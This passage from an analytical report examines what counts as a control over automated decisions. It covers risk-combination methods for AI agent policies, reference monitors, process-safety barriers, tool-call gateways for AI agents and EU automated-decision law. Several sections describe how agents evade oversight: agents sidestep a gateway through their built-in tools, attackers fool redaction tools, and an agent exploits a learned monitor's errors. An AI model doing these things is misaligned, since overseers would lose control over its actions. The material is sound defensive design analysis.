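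In their first example, a policy stops an agent from calling an outside service if the call depends on a message containing confidential information about a company, XYZ Corp. A user's first message gives unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", and the second asks the agent to turn "these numbers" into a press release for an investor call. Neither message names the company, so a classifier might assign a probability of 0.45 that the first is about XYZ Corp and 0.25 that the second is. A control that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message flags neither and allows the agent to call the service.

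But the call breaks the policy if either message is about the company. If the two estimates are independent, the probability of a violation is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or 0.5875, which is over the threshold. The control lost the information it needed to block the call when it rounded each estimate first.

The estimates may not be independent, however. If the second message is about the company only when the first one is, the combined probability is 0.45, and the call would go ahead. If the two are never about the company at the same time, it is 0.70. The low figure seems more realistic here, since "these numbers" refers back to the first message. Keeping the estimates is therefore not enough to determine the verdict, because someone still has to decide what to assume about how they are related. Kaptein and colleagues' formula for combining policies assumes independence.

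Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume the worst case. In their second example, an employee asks an agent to remove the sensitive data from one file, merge the result with a second file and send it to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing. Sensitive data leaks if the first file is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if the second file is sensitive.

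If the three events are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Adding the 20% from the second file and subtracting the 1.8% chance that both happen gives 27.2%.

The worst case is easier to see in 100 runs of the task. The redaction fails in 10 runs, and in the worst case all 10 are among the 90 where the first file is sensitive. This could happen if the tool always misses a particular kind of data that the file contains. The second file is sensitive in 20 runs, and the most leaks occur if none of these overlap with the 10 failures. That makes 30 leaks, the most the three rates allow. If the company blocks transfers with a leak risk of 30% or more, it would block this one under the worst-case calculation and allow it under the independent calculation.

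The gap is only 2.8 percentage points, but it changes the verdict because the limit is exactly 30%. The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, assuming independence cuts the calculated chance of failure from 10% to 1%. But a tool that misses something the first time will probably miss it again, so the actual chance stays near 10%.

Calculating the exact worst case quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that it can overstate the worst-case risk but never understate it, so if the approximate figure is below the limit, the exact worst case is too.

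The method was tested on recorded sequences of agent actions from two benchmarks, and on a set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software. The table shows the share of unsafe transfers that each method blocked on the first agent benchmark, Intercode, in which an agent carries out tasks with typed commands.

| Limit on leak risk | Rounding each estimate first | Assuming independence | Worst-case method |
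|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.6% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 50% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 100% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 63.6% | 100% |

The worst-case method made no false blocks on Intercode in this test. On the other agent benchmark, it also blocked every unsafe action, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. It took about a fifth to a third of a second on average for the agent tasks and nearly two seconds for the cryptographic ones.

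The 100% figures follow from how the test defined "unsafe". An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit, so a method that never understates the worst case will catch every unsafe action. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and left out the larger agent tasks, for which they could not calculate an exact answer. The low number of false blocks is more informative, because it shows that the approximation stays close to the exact worst case on small tasks. The test did not measure how many real leaks any of the methods would prevent.

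Assuming independence can also make a control too strict. In another test, the researchers specified that all the files in a task tended to be sensitive together, so having several files added less risk than if they were independent. With a 20% limit, only 61% of the blocks made by assuming independence were correct, compared with 98% for the worst-case method, which could take the relationship into account.

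Without such information, the worst-case method becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 64% if the risks are independent, but 100% in the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can rise to 1 in long tasks even when every individual risk is tiny. The control would then block everything, as it would with an infinite H.

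The method also depends on knowing how often each tool fails. The researchers suggest testing each tool on labelled examples and using a cautious upper estimate, so that a tool with no failures in 100 trials would get a failure rate of about 3%. They assume that attackers cannot change this rate, even attackers who know the policy, the tools and the rates. The assumption could hold if the tools see only trusted inputs or are robust to manipulation, but the researchers leave it to others to check this.

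This is a serious limitation for systems that face deliberate attack. If an attacker finds a way of writing account numbers that the redaction tool always misses, the tool's failure rate rises from 10% to 100%. The true risk of a leak in the file-sharing example is then at least 90%, but the control still calculates 30%. The forged message in the experiment that Zabolotnii cites exploited a similar weakness. A rule that tests the amount of a transfer does not have this weakness.

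### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

The estimates may also be wrong without any attacker, because the model has learned a mistaken picture of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a control that allows for this. They compare it to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the available data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could hide a minority's correct warning. If the committee instead adopts the highest prediction of harm, the true risk can be no higher than that prediction.

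Real theories are not equally plausible, so the control uses only those whose plausibility is above a cut-off. It assigns each theory a prior plausibility and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then rejects an action if any of the remaining theories puts the probability of harm above a limit. Suppose three theories have plausibilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 40%. The weighted average is 3.2%, so a control that compared the average with a 10% limit would allow the action. A cautious control with the same limit would reject it if the third theory were included. If the cut-off excluded that theory, the highest prediction would be 2% and the control would allow the action.

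Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a low enough cut-off, the highest prediction is very likely to be at or above the true probability of harm at every step. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered, and the cut-off must be lower the less plausible that theory seemed at the start. If its initial plausibility was one in 1,000, a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below one in 20,000. A cut-off that low includes some very unlikely theories, which makes the control likely to reject harmless actions.

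The paper's experiment shows this trade-off. A simulated agent repeatedly chose between ten options whose average rewards it had to learn. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. With a very low cut-off, the control rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high cut-off, the control rejected few actions and the agent often died. At middling cut-offs, the control did about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound unless the guarantee is worth a large loss of usefulness.

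One control in the experiment used the true probabilities with a limit of 10% risk per action, and the agent still died often because the limit was too loose. If every action carried a 10% risk, the agent would have about a 93% chance of dying within the 25 steps of an episode. This is Huemer's problem of the two permitted actions, extended to 25 actions.

Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method in practice. Nobody yet knows how to limit its overcaution, or how to search efficiently for the cautious theories in a realistic system. The control would also have to use a learned approximation of the probabilities, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the approximation's mistakes. Such an agent would resemble the attacker that Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume is absent, except that it would be the system under control.

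Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea further. They describe a predictor that learns to estimate probabilities but never receives a reward for the consequences of its predictions, so that it has no reason to mislead anyone. A separate control compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. If releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the control withholds the answer. (The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

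This rule differs from Elkan's because log-odds measure relative changes. Suppose the control withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. It will withhold an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, but release one that raises it from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the harm is equally severe in both cases, the second answer adds 100 times as much expected harm. A relative rule may make sense for catastrophes that are normally very unlikely, but it would be poorly suited to a bank's decisions.

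The 2026 paper also distinguishes the limit on each answer from a second limit on the extra risk of the whole deployment, which is relevant to the problem of accumulating risks. The control does not enforce the second limit, but the paper uses it to define a dangerous predictor and argues that training is unlikely to produce one if certain assumptions hold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, explains that the argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but not one-off honest mistakes. But LawZero hopes to use the predictor to judge the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones, where such mistakes would matter a great deal.

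The comparison with withholding also depends on withholding being the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding has its own risks. Banks often face such risks. For Isabel's bank, both blocking and doing nothing could cause harm, so neither was a safe baseline for judging the other.

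## The view that a control is whatever can reliably stop the action

Bank of America's Fraud Filter used fixed indicators and returned clear verdicts, yet it froze nothing for two months in 2020. The fault had nothing to do with whether those verdicts were rules or thresholds. Safety and security engineers would ask whether the mechanism could stop the action, how often it would fail, and how anyone would find out. On this view, a risk score can count as part of a control, but not a strict rule that the system can ignore.

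Other professions use "control" more loosely. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. This covers locked doors and staff training, as well as a risk score that leads an analyst to better decisions. Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. Requiring two signatures on a large payment is a preventive control, and comparing a firm's books with its bank statements every month is a detective one.

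Detective controls are useful when someone can reverse the action. A company that runs a monthly comparison may recover a duplicate payment from an honest supplier, and employees who know about the comparison may steal less. But by the time Kroo lifted Mr H's restriction, his other payments had already failed. When nobody can undo the action, finding it afterwards helps only with the next one. Computer security and process safety have each developed a narrower test for mechanisms that have to stop something.

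### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The danger was that a user with legitimate access could write a program to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

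The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can defeat it. It must always run. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write data, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

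The size requirement also explains why attack tests are weak evidence of security. A successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but Anderson argued that a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown.

No large fraud model could meet the size requirement, but a designer can keep the model outside the monitor and have a small program read the score and withhold any payment that scores 75 or more. Engineers could then verify that the program stops every such payment, though this would not verify that the scores are right.

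### Barriers in process safety

Chemical engineers often draw accident scenarios as bow ties, with threats such as overfilling a tank on the left, the loss of control at the knot, and the consequences on the right. Barriers lie along the lines connecting these parts. The bow tie handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, defines a barrier as a measure that on its own can stop a threat from causing a loss of control, or can reduce the consequences afterwards. CCPS gives "control" as another name for a barrier, and requires every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable.

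The words "on its own" exclude many supposed barriers. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper about the handbook, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) describe a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers before the loss of control and 32 after it. They warn that such lists can persuade managers that an accident is impossible. Applying the three tests typically leaves one to five barriers between a threat and the loss of control. Training, inspection and audits come off the diagram because they keep barriers working but could not stop an accident by themselves.

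An active barrier must also detect, decide and act. A passive barrier, such as the wall around a storage tank, does not need to do any of these. In an emergency shutdown system, the barrier consists of the pressure sensor, the logic that interprets its reading, and the shutdown valve. Neither the sensor nor the valve is a barrier on its own. In a payment system, the scoring model detects, the threshold decides and the enforcement point acts. Bank of America's filter lacked an enforcement point.

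People can do the detecting, deciding or acting in a control, and CCPS recognises barriers in which they do all three. By that standard, an analyst who has to release each suspicious payment can be a control, provided that the payment cannot go out until the analyst releases it.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* adds that neither the initiating event nor any other layer may impair an independent layer. Its seven core attributes include access security and management of change, which come close to Anderson's requirement against tampering. According to *Auditing IPLs* (2014), engineers usually settle effectiveness and independence during the risk analysis but often leave auditability until someone has to do the audit.

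Johnson and colleagues are also sceptical of numerical scores for the condition of barriers and prefer a simple colour code, partly because people can game a complicated score. Some companies tried numerical scores and gave them up. Johnson and colleagues insist that assessing a risk does not reduce it. To reduce it, someone has to stop the operation, repair a barrier or add another.

### Proposals for AI agents

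In 2026 several designers wrote similar tests for AI agents. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system in which the framework running an agent pauses before each tool call and waits for a decision. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. Each agent has a "passport", a signed record of what it may do, such as making payments of up to $5,000 each. The system checks that the passport is active, that it covers this kind of action, and that a policy exists for it. It then applies the policy's rules one by one and denies the call if any rule fires.

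Uchibeke requires five properties:

- **Determinism.** The same request, passport and policy always produce the same verdict, and no AI model takes part in the evaluation.
- **Completeness.** Every valid request receives a verdict.
- **Fail closed.** An invalid passport or a missing policy produces a denial.
- **Non-bypassability.** The tool call cannot execute unless the verdict is "allow".
- **Auditability.** Every decision produces a signed log entry.

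Completeness here is weaker than complete mediation. It means that every request the system receives gets an answer, but not that every action reaches the system as a request. The second guarantee falls under non-bypassability, the one property the algorithm cannot provide. Uchibeke says that it holds only if the framework calls the check every time.

The system also judges each call separately. Six transfers of $5,000 would each be within the limit on single payments, but together they would total $30,000, exceeding the sample passport's daily limit of $25,000. Uchibeke acknowledges this kind of attack and plans to track running totals in a later version.

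*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate computer and checks an agent's tool calls against rules the agent can neither read nor change. In tests with two agent systems, Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools for files, the web and typed commands switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway entirely. The gateway therefore did not control the action, even though it had not malfunctioned.

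The obvious remedy is to disable the other tools, but somebody has to find them all first. Kodathala also proposes a stronger remedy, in which the gateway holds the passwords and keys that the tools need and uses them only after approving a call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no key to the bank's payment system.

*External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026), an Internet-Draft by independent researcher Felix B., makes separation of this kind its central requirement. Internet-Drafts are working documents that lapse within six months unless renewed, so this one has no standing as a standard. The draft sets six conditions. Execution must require an "allow" decision in advance, and that decision must come from outside the "trust domain" of whatever carries out the action. Any denial, timeout or missing evidence must stop the action. The executor must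 be unable to approve its own action, bypass the check or forge a decision. The decision must apply to the exact action that follows, and an outsider must be able to tell approved executions from unapproved ones.

B. calls a mechanism that only appears to meet these conditions a "surrogate boundary". For example, a system might record every approval with an unforgeable signature before acting. The records would prove that a decision came before each action, but not that a refusal would have stopped it, because the system might have acted anyway.

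Uchibeke's design probably counts as a surrogate boundary under B.'s test. B. defines the executor broadly enough to include the framework that runs the agent, and in Uchibeke's design that framework has to call the check. Uchibeke accepts that anyone who controls the framework can skip the check. Getting the verdict from a remote server would not prevent this.

B.'s demand for an outside authority is hard to satisfy completely. Kodathala's gateway is outside the agent's reach, but whoever controls the gateway's computer can defeat it. Anderson similarly worried that any of the programmers who built the reference monitor might leave a hidden way in, and wanted people with full security clearance to write it. A designer therefore has to say whose interference the control should withstand. For example, a separate server inside a bank may protect the bank from its own AI agent without protecting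 customers from the bank.

Wu's scheme for financial transfers, in which an approval leads to a separate grant, requires deterministic decisions but leaves complete mediation (checking every transfer) to whoever installs it. When Wu had 32 processes try to use one grant at the same moment, exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials, so no approval led to two payments. But an agent that already held the bank's password could still pay without a grant. On this view, a product that conforms to Wu's specification is not a control if the company installing it leaves agents another way to pay.

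### What the tests have in common

ISO 31000 defines a control so broadly that its definition has almost nothing in common with the others except that a control has some effect on risk. The stricter tests have much more in common with one another.

| Requirement | Reference monitor | Process-safety barrier | Uchibeke | B. | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can stop the action | Yes | Yes, if it is preventive | Yes | Yes | Depends on installation |
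| The action has no way round it | Yes | Implied by "on its own" | Yes, if the framework calls it | Yes | Depends on installation |
| What it controls cannot disable it | Yes | Yes, as independence | Yes, if the framework is sound | Yes | Depends on installation |
| Someone can check it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It fails closed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if evidence is missing |
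| It is deterministic | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

The first four requirements appear in every column in some form, although Wu leaves three of them to the installer. Determinism appears in only two columns. Process safety accepts people as barriers, and an operator will not respond to an alarm identically every time, so it could hardly require determinism. Determinism does make a control easier to test and audit.

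Uchibeke's own reasoning suggests that resistance to manipulation matters more than repeatability. A language model used as a check can give repeatable answers if its operator turns off the randomness. Uchibeke still would not accept it, because the model learned which requests to permit, and an attacker can word a request so that the model permits it. If a forged message gets a harmful payment approved, a deterministic model will approve the payment again when given the same input.

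Failing closed is also missing from the older lists, and it is not always safe. In *Response to Consultation*, a practitioner's submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), P proposes the rule "no credential, no action" for AI agents. Payments and irreversible actions would fail closed. For machinery, where a sudden shutdown can be dangerous, P would disable the powerful moving parts but keep the sensors and communications running. Minor reversible actions could continue for a limited time on an earlier approval. The right fallback depends on what happens if the action doesn't take place.

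### What a block cannot guarantee

Even a perfect block can enforce only certain kinds of rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a policy. The monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done and is about to do, not on what it will do later or might have done instead.

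Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if each run of the program can be judged separately, nothing later in a run can undo a violation, and every violation can be identified after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties. Each one requires that some bad thing never happens. An example is "Send no messages after reading a file." The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program at its next attempt to send a message.

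A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce a duty to do something eventually. Suppose the law requires that every approved claimant eventually receive a benefit. If the money has not arrived by Friday, it may still arrive on Monday, so no finite record can prove a violation. The monitor therefore never has a violation to act on, and halting the program would ensure that the money never came. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but the seller can still stop without providing the service.

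Adding a deadline does not let a monitor ensure that a benefit is paid. A rule that the benefit must arrive within 14 days is a safety property, because a violation is clear on day 15. But a monitor cannot enforce the rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of days, a monitor could enforce it by stopping the program just before the limit, but the claimant would still not be paid.

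A monitor also cannot enforce rules that depend on what would have happened with different inputs. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different if the secret had been different, which a single run cannot show. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which may block harmless actions too. A rule that a loan decision must not depend on the applicant's sex also requires knowing what the decision would have been for an otherwise identical applicant of the other sex.

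The theorem also shows why reliability alone is a poor measure of a block. The definition of enforcement does not count false blocks, so a monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces every looser one. A monitor that permits nothing therefore enforces every safety property perfectly.

These limits apply to monitors that can only watch and halt. A mechanism that can also insert actions can do more. A benefits office could use software to release the money whenever a fraud review missed its deadline, but the software would need authority to pay and would sometimes pay fraudsters. Bank of America's customers needed a mechanism like this, because a check on freezes could have kept their accounts open but could not have made the bank finish its investigations.

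### A block's failure rate

A real block sometimes fails, so its reliability is a probability. Suppose an AI agent makes 12 dangerous requests a year and its control fails to stop 1 in 100 of them. The expected number of harms is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years.

Suppose the company adds a second control with the same failure rate. If the two fail independently, a request gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and the expected number of harms falls to 0.0012 a year. But some failures may affect both controls at once. If a tenth of each control's failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.001. The remaining failures coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total probability is then 0.001081, which gives about 0.013 expected harms a year.

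| Controls | Chance that a dangerous request gets through | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.12 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01% | 0.0012 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 0.013 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.100% | 0.012 |

The shared failures make the pair about eleven times worse than the independent calculation predicts, and adding a third control barely helps. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the true share could be much larger, for instance if both controls consult the same customer database. Two copies of the same deterministic rule would be even worse than running the redaction tool twice, because they make all the same mistakes.

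Even experienced engineers get the dependencies in these calculations wrong. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites had to work out how likely their tanks were to overflow. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven of these studies in detail for the British safety regulator. Some were inconsistent in how they handled dependencies between the layers of protection and the events that could start an overflow. Most used some data that was inappropriate or very uncertain, and only one included a test of how much its answer changed when an input changed.

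At one site in the review, two layers overlapped because both relied on people to carry out a manual shutdown in time, although each detected an overfull tank separately. In the first layer, operators watched the level gauges and started the shutdown if a tank was too full. In the second, a separately wired alarm sounded at the jetty, where other operators would contact the ship and the staff on site, who would stop the pumps and close the valves.

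A failure rate of 1 in 100 may also be optimistic. According to a presentation by the regulator (HSE, 2016), the international standard for safety systems in process plants requires engineers to assume that an ordinary control system used as a layer of protection cuts risk by a factor of less than 10. For the 12 requests, that would mean more than 1.2 expected harms a year.

The failure rate must cover every part of the control. *Understanding IPL boundaries* (2018) gives the example of a valve that should release pressure before a vessel bursts. Its pipes must carry enough gas, so the calculation has to include any other valve or fitting that could obstruct them. Suppose a fraud control's model misses 5% of dangerous requests, and its block fails on 0.1% of those the model catches. The control then fails on about 5.1% of dangerous requests, and a perfect block would reduce that only to 5%.

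None of these figures includes the effect of an attacker. An attacker could find one request that gets through and send it every time, which would raise the expected harms from 0.12 to 12 a year.

### The conditions for a control

Taken together, the stricter tests support five conditions for calling a mechanism a control over an action:

1. It detects the action, reaches a verdict and can withhold execution before the harm occurs.
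2. The action has no other route to its effect.
3. Whoever or whatever proposes the action cannot alter the mechanism, switch it off or approve the action alone.
4. When it breaks or lacks information, it falls back on the outcome that its designers have judged safer, which for an irreversible payment is usually refusal.
5. Someone can test all of it, from detection to enforcement, and estimate how often it fails.

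A score alone does not meet the first condition, since a payment that Stripe only marks for review still goes ahead. The score could be the part of a control that does the detecting, and it may count as a control in ISO 31000's sense if reviewers act on it.

A warning fails the third condition if the employee or agent proposing the action can dismiss it. The "warn" verdict in Yang's software also fails the first condition, because the action executes anyway. But if the action waits until a second person confirms it, the warning is part of a human barrier and could meet all five conditions. The barrier's failure rate would then depend mostly on how often the second person approves something harmful.

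A score that triggers a block can meet the first condition, as Stripe's does for high-risk payments. The other conditions depend on the installation. If a shop also takes cards through another company, the block does not cover those payments. When Stripe cannot produce a score, it authorises the payment, which B. would call failing open. That may suit a shop selling cheap downloads, but it would be a strange choice for a bank sending $50,000 abroad. The failure rate must also include every fraud that scores below the threshold. In the invented example of 1,000 payments, a threshold of 75 missed 2 of the 10 frauds, so that control would fail for 1 fraud in 5 even if the block never malfunctioned.

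## The view in law that reliance can turn a score into a decision

A risk score alone is not a control by the engineers' test. But the company that produces the score may still be deciding what happens to someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, took this position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a credit score that the lender was free to ignore. The ruling is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the agency that produced the score.

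### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets this right as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains.

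There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

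All of these rights require a "decision", a word the GDPR does not define. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends businesses estimates of how likely consumers are to do things such as repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong.

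SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information such as scores to its clients, and that the clients, in this case a lender, made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

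The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and no person took part in calculating the score. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal, but it meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22. The most likely was authorisation under a German law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this law qualified, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, and noted that without a valid national law SCHUFA would be breaching Article 22.

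### The gap in protection

The CJEU's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave people like OQ unprotected. If only the bank's refusal could count as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, because it had not made an automated decision. The bank might owe her one but could not provide it, because a bank generally does not know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU also saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22. For instance, a bank could have a clerk sign every refusal and then argue that its decisions were not solely automated.

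This argument shows that OQ needed protection more convincingly than it shows that a score is a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog about constitutional law, found it unclear whether a SCHUFA score could be considered a decision, and noted that the CJEU had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

The CJEU could instead have closed the gap by placing the duties on the bank. It could have held that a refusal is solely automated whenever staff routinely follow the score, and that a bank must not rely on a score it cannot explain. Banks would then have had to get the explanations from SCHUFA by contract. This approach would have stayed closer to the ordinary meaning of "decision". However, OQ's rights would have depended on what her bank had negotiated, and only SCHUFA could check how a wrong entry in its records had affected her score.

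A decision theorist would object that SCHUFA did not set the threshold. SCHUFA might have estimated that OQ had a 90% chance of repaying, but the lender judged that too low. A lender that charged more interest might have accepted her. Under Elkan's rule, the right threshold depends on the lender's gains and losses, which SCHUFA does not share. On this view, the lender made the decision, and SCHUFA supplied one of the numbers it needed.

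The objection is correct about lending policy, but that doesn't help OQ much. The lender may have applied the same threshold to every applicant, in which case the score was the only part of the process that was about her. The two positions are also compatible, since the CJEU accepted that the lender's refusal might be an automated decision too, and its argument about the gap applies even then.

Under this view, SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its clients do. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks, and one refuses every low-scoring applicant while the other treats the score as a minor consideration. Calculating the score is a decision in relation to the first bank, but probably not the second. SCHUFA cannot tell from its own records how each bank uses the score, so it would have to ask its clients or treat every score as a decision.

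### When the score is one input among many

The CJEU did not say how strong the reliance has to be. It referred to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, a score that plays a "determining role", and a finding about "almost all cases". A lender could draw strongly on a score and still depart from it in a quarter of cases, and the judgment does not settle whether producing that score would be a decision.

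The weight a bank gives a score is a poor guide to whether that score decides the outcome. Suppose a bank rates applicants out of 100 on an agency's score (30% of the total), their income (40%) and their account history (30%), and lends if the total is at least 75. Full marks for income and account history add up to only 70, so the bank will refuse anyone with an agency score below about 17, however strong the rest of their application. For these applicants, an input with a weight of 30% works like one of Lavi's required conditions. If the bank lowered its threshold to 65, no agency score could exclude an applicant on its own.

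A test that asks whether a different score would have changed the result would also be too broad. An applicant with an agency score of 40, an income rating of 80 and a third rating of 90 gets a total of 71, and the bank refuses the loan. She would have got it with an agency score of 54, but also with an income rating of 90. By that test, whoever supplied her salary figure would also have made a decision about her. A "determining role" must mean something stronger, perhaps that a poor score usually leads to refusal even when the rest of the file is good.

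If the bank's software refuses the applicant without any human involvement, the refusal is itself an automated decision. Whether the agency's score also counts as one then matters mainly for the agency's duties to her. It matters more if an officer makes the final decision, because Article 22 may then not apply to the bank.

Refusal rates are also weak evidence of reliance. Suppose 100 applicants have poor scores and a bank refuses 97 of them. If 95 of the 100 also have low incomes and a history of missed payments, a careful officer might have refused most of those 95 without seeing the score. The other 5 applicants, whose files are otherwise strong, are more informative, but the bank could have reached 97 refusals by refusing only 2 of them or all 5. The CJEU did not have to address this problem, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that a low score led to refusal.

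### What a scored person can find out

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what an organisation has to tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

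An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information she was given.

The CJEU held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. But the complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. If the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency has to explain the difference.

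The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the bank could tell the applicant with a total of 71 that she would have got the loan with an income rating of 90 or an agency score of 54. The income figure is useful to her, but the agency score is not much use until the agency explains how she could raise it from 40 to 54. This gap worried the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, and it would reopen if agencies had no duty to explain.

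Such explanations can also be selective. If an agency's model penalised certain postcodes, the agency could tell an applicant how a higher income would have affected the score but not how a different address would have. This should be harder to do because the CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that such an agency must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Kroll's zero-knowledge proofs would probably not satisfy the duty to explain, because CK would not learn the agency's rules from them.

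### Human involvement in British and Californian law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. These provisions came into force in February 2026. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left.

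The Act also ended the general prohibition on automating significant decisions. British organisations may now automate them if they tell people about the decisions and let people make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer mainly relied on. The privacy agency dropped this provision, which would have been close to the SCHUFA judgment, from the final version. Businesses that already use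 the covered technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, must comply by 1 January 2027.

The three approaches would probably classify a lender's use of a poor credit score as follows.

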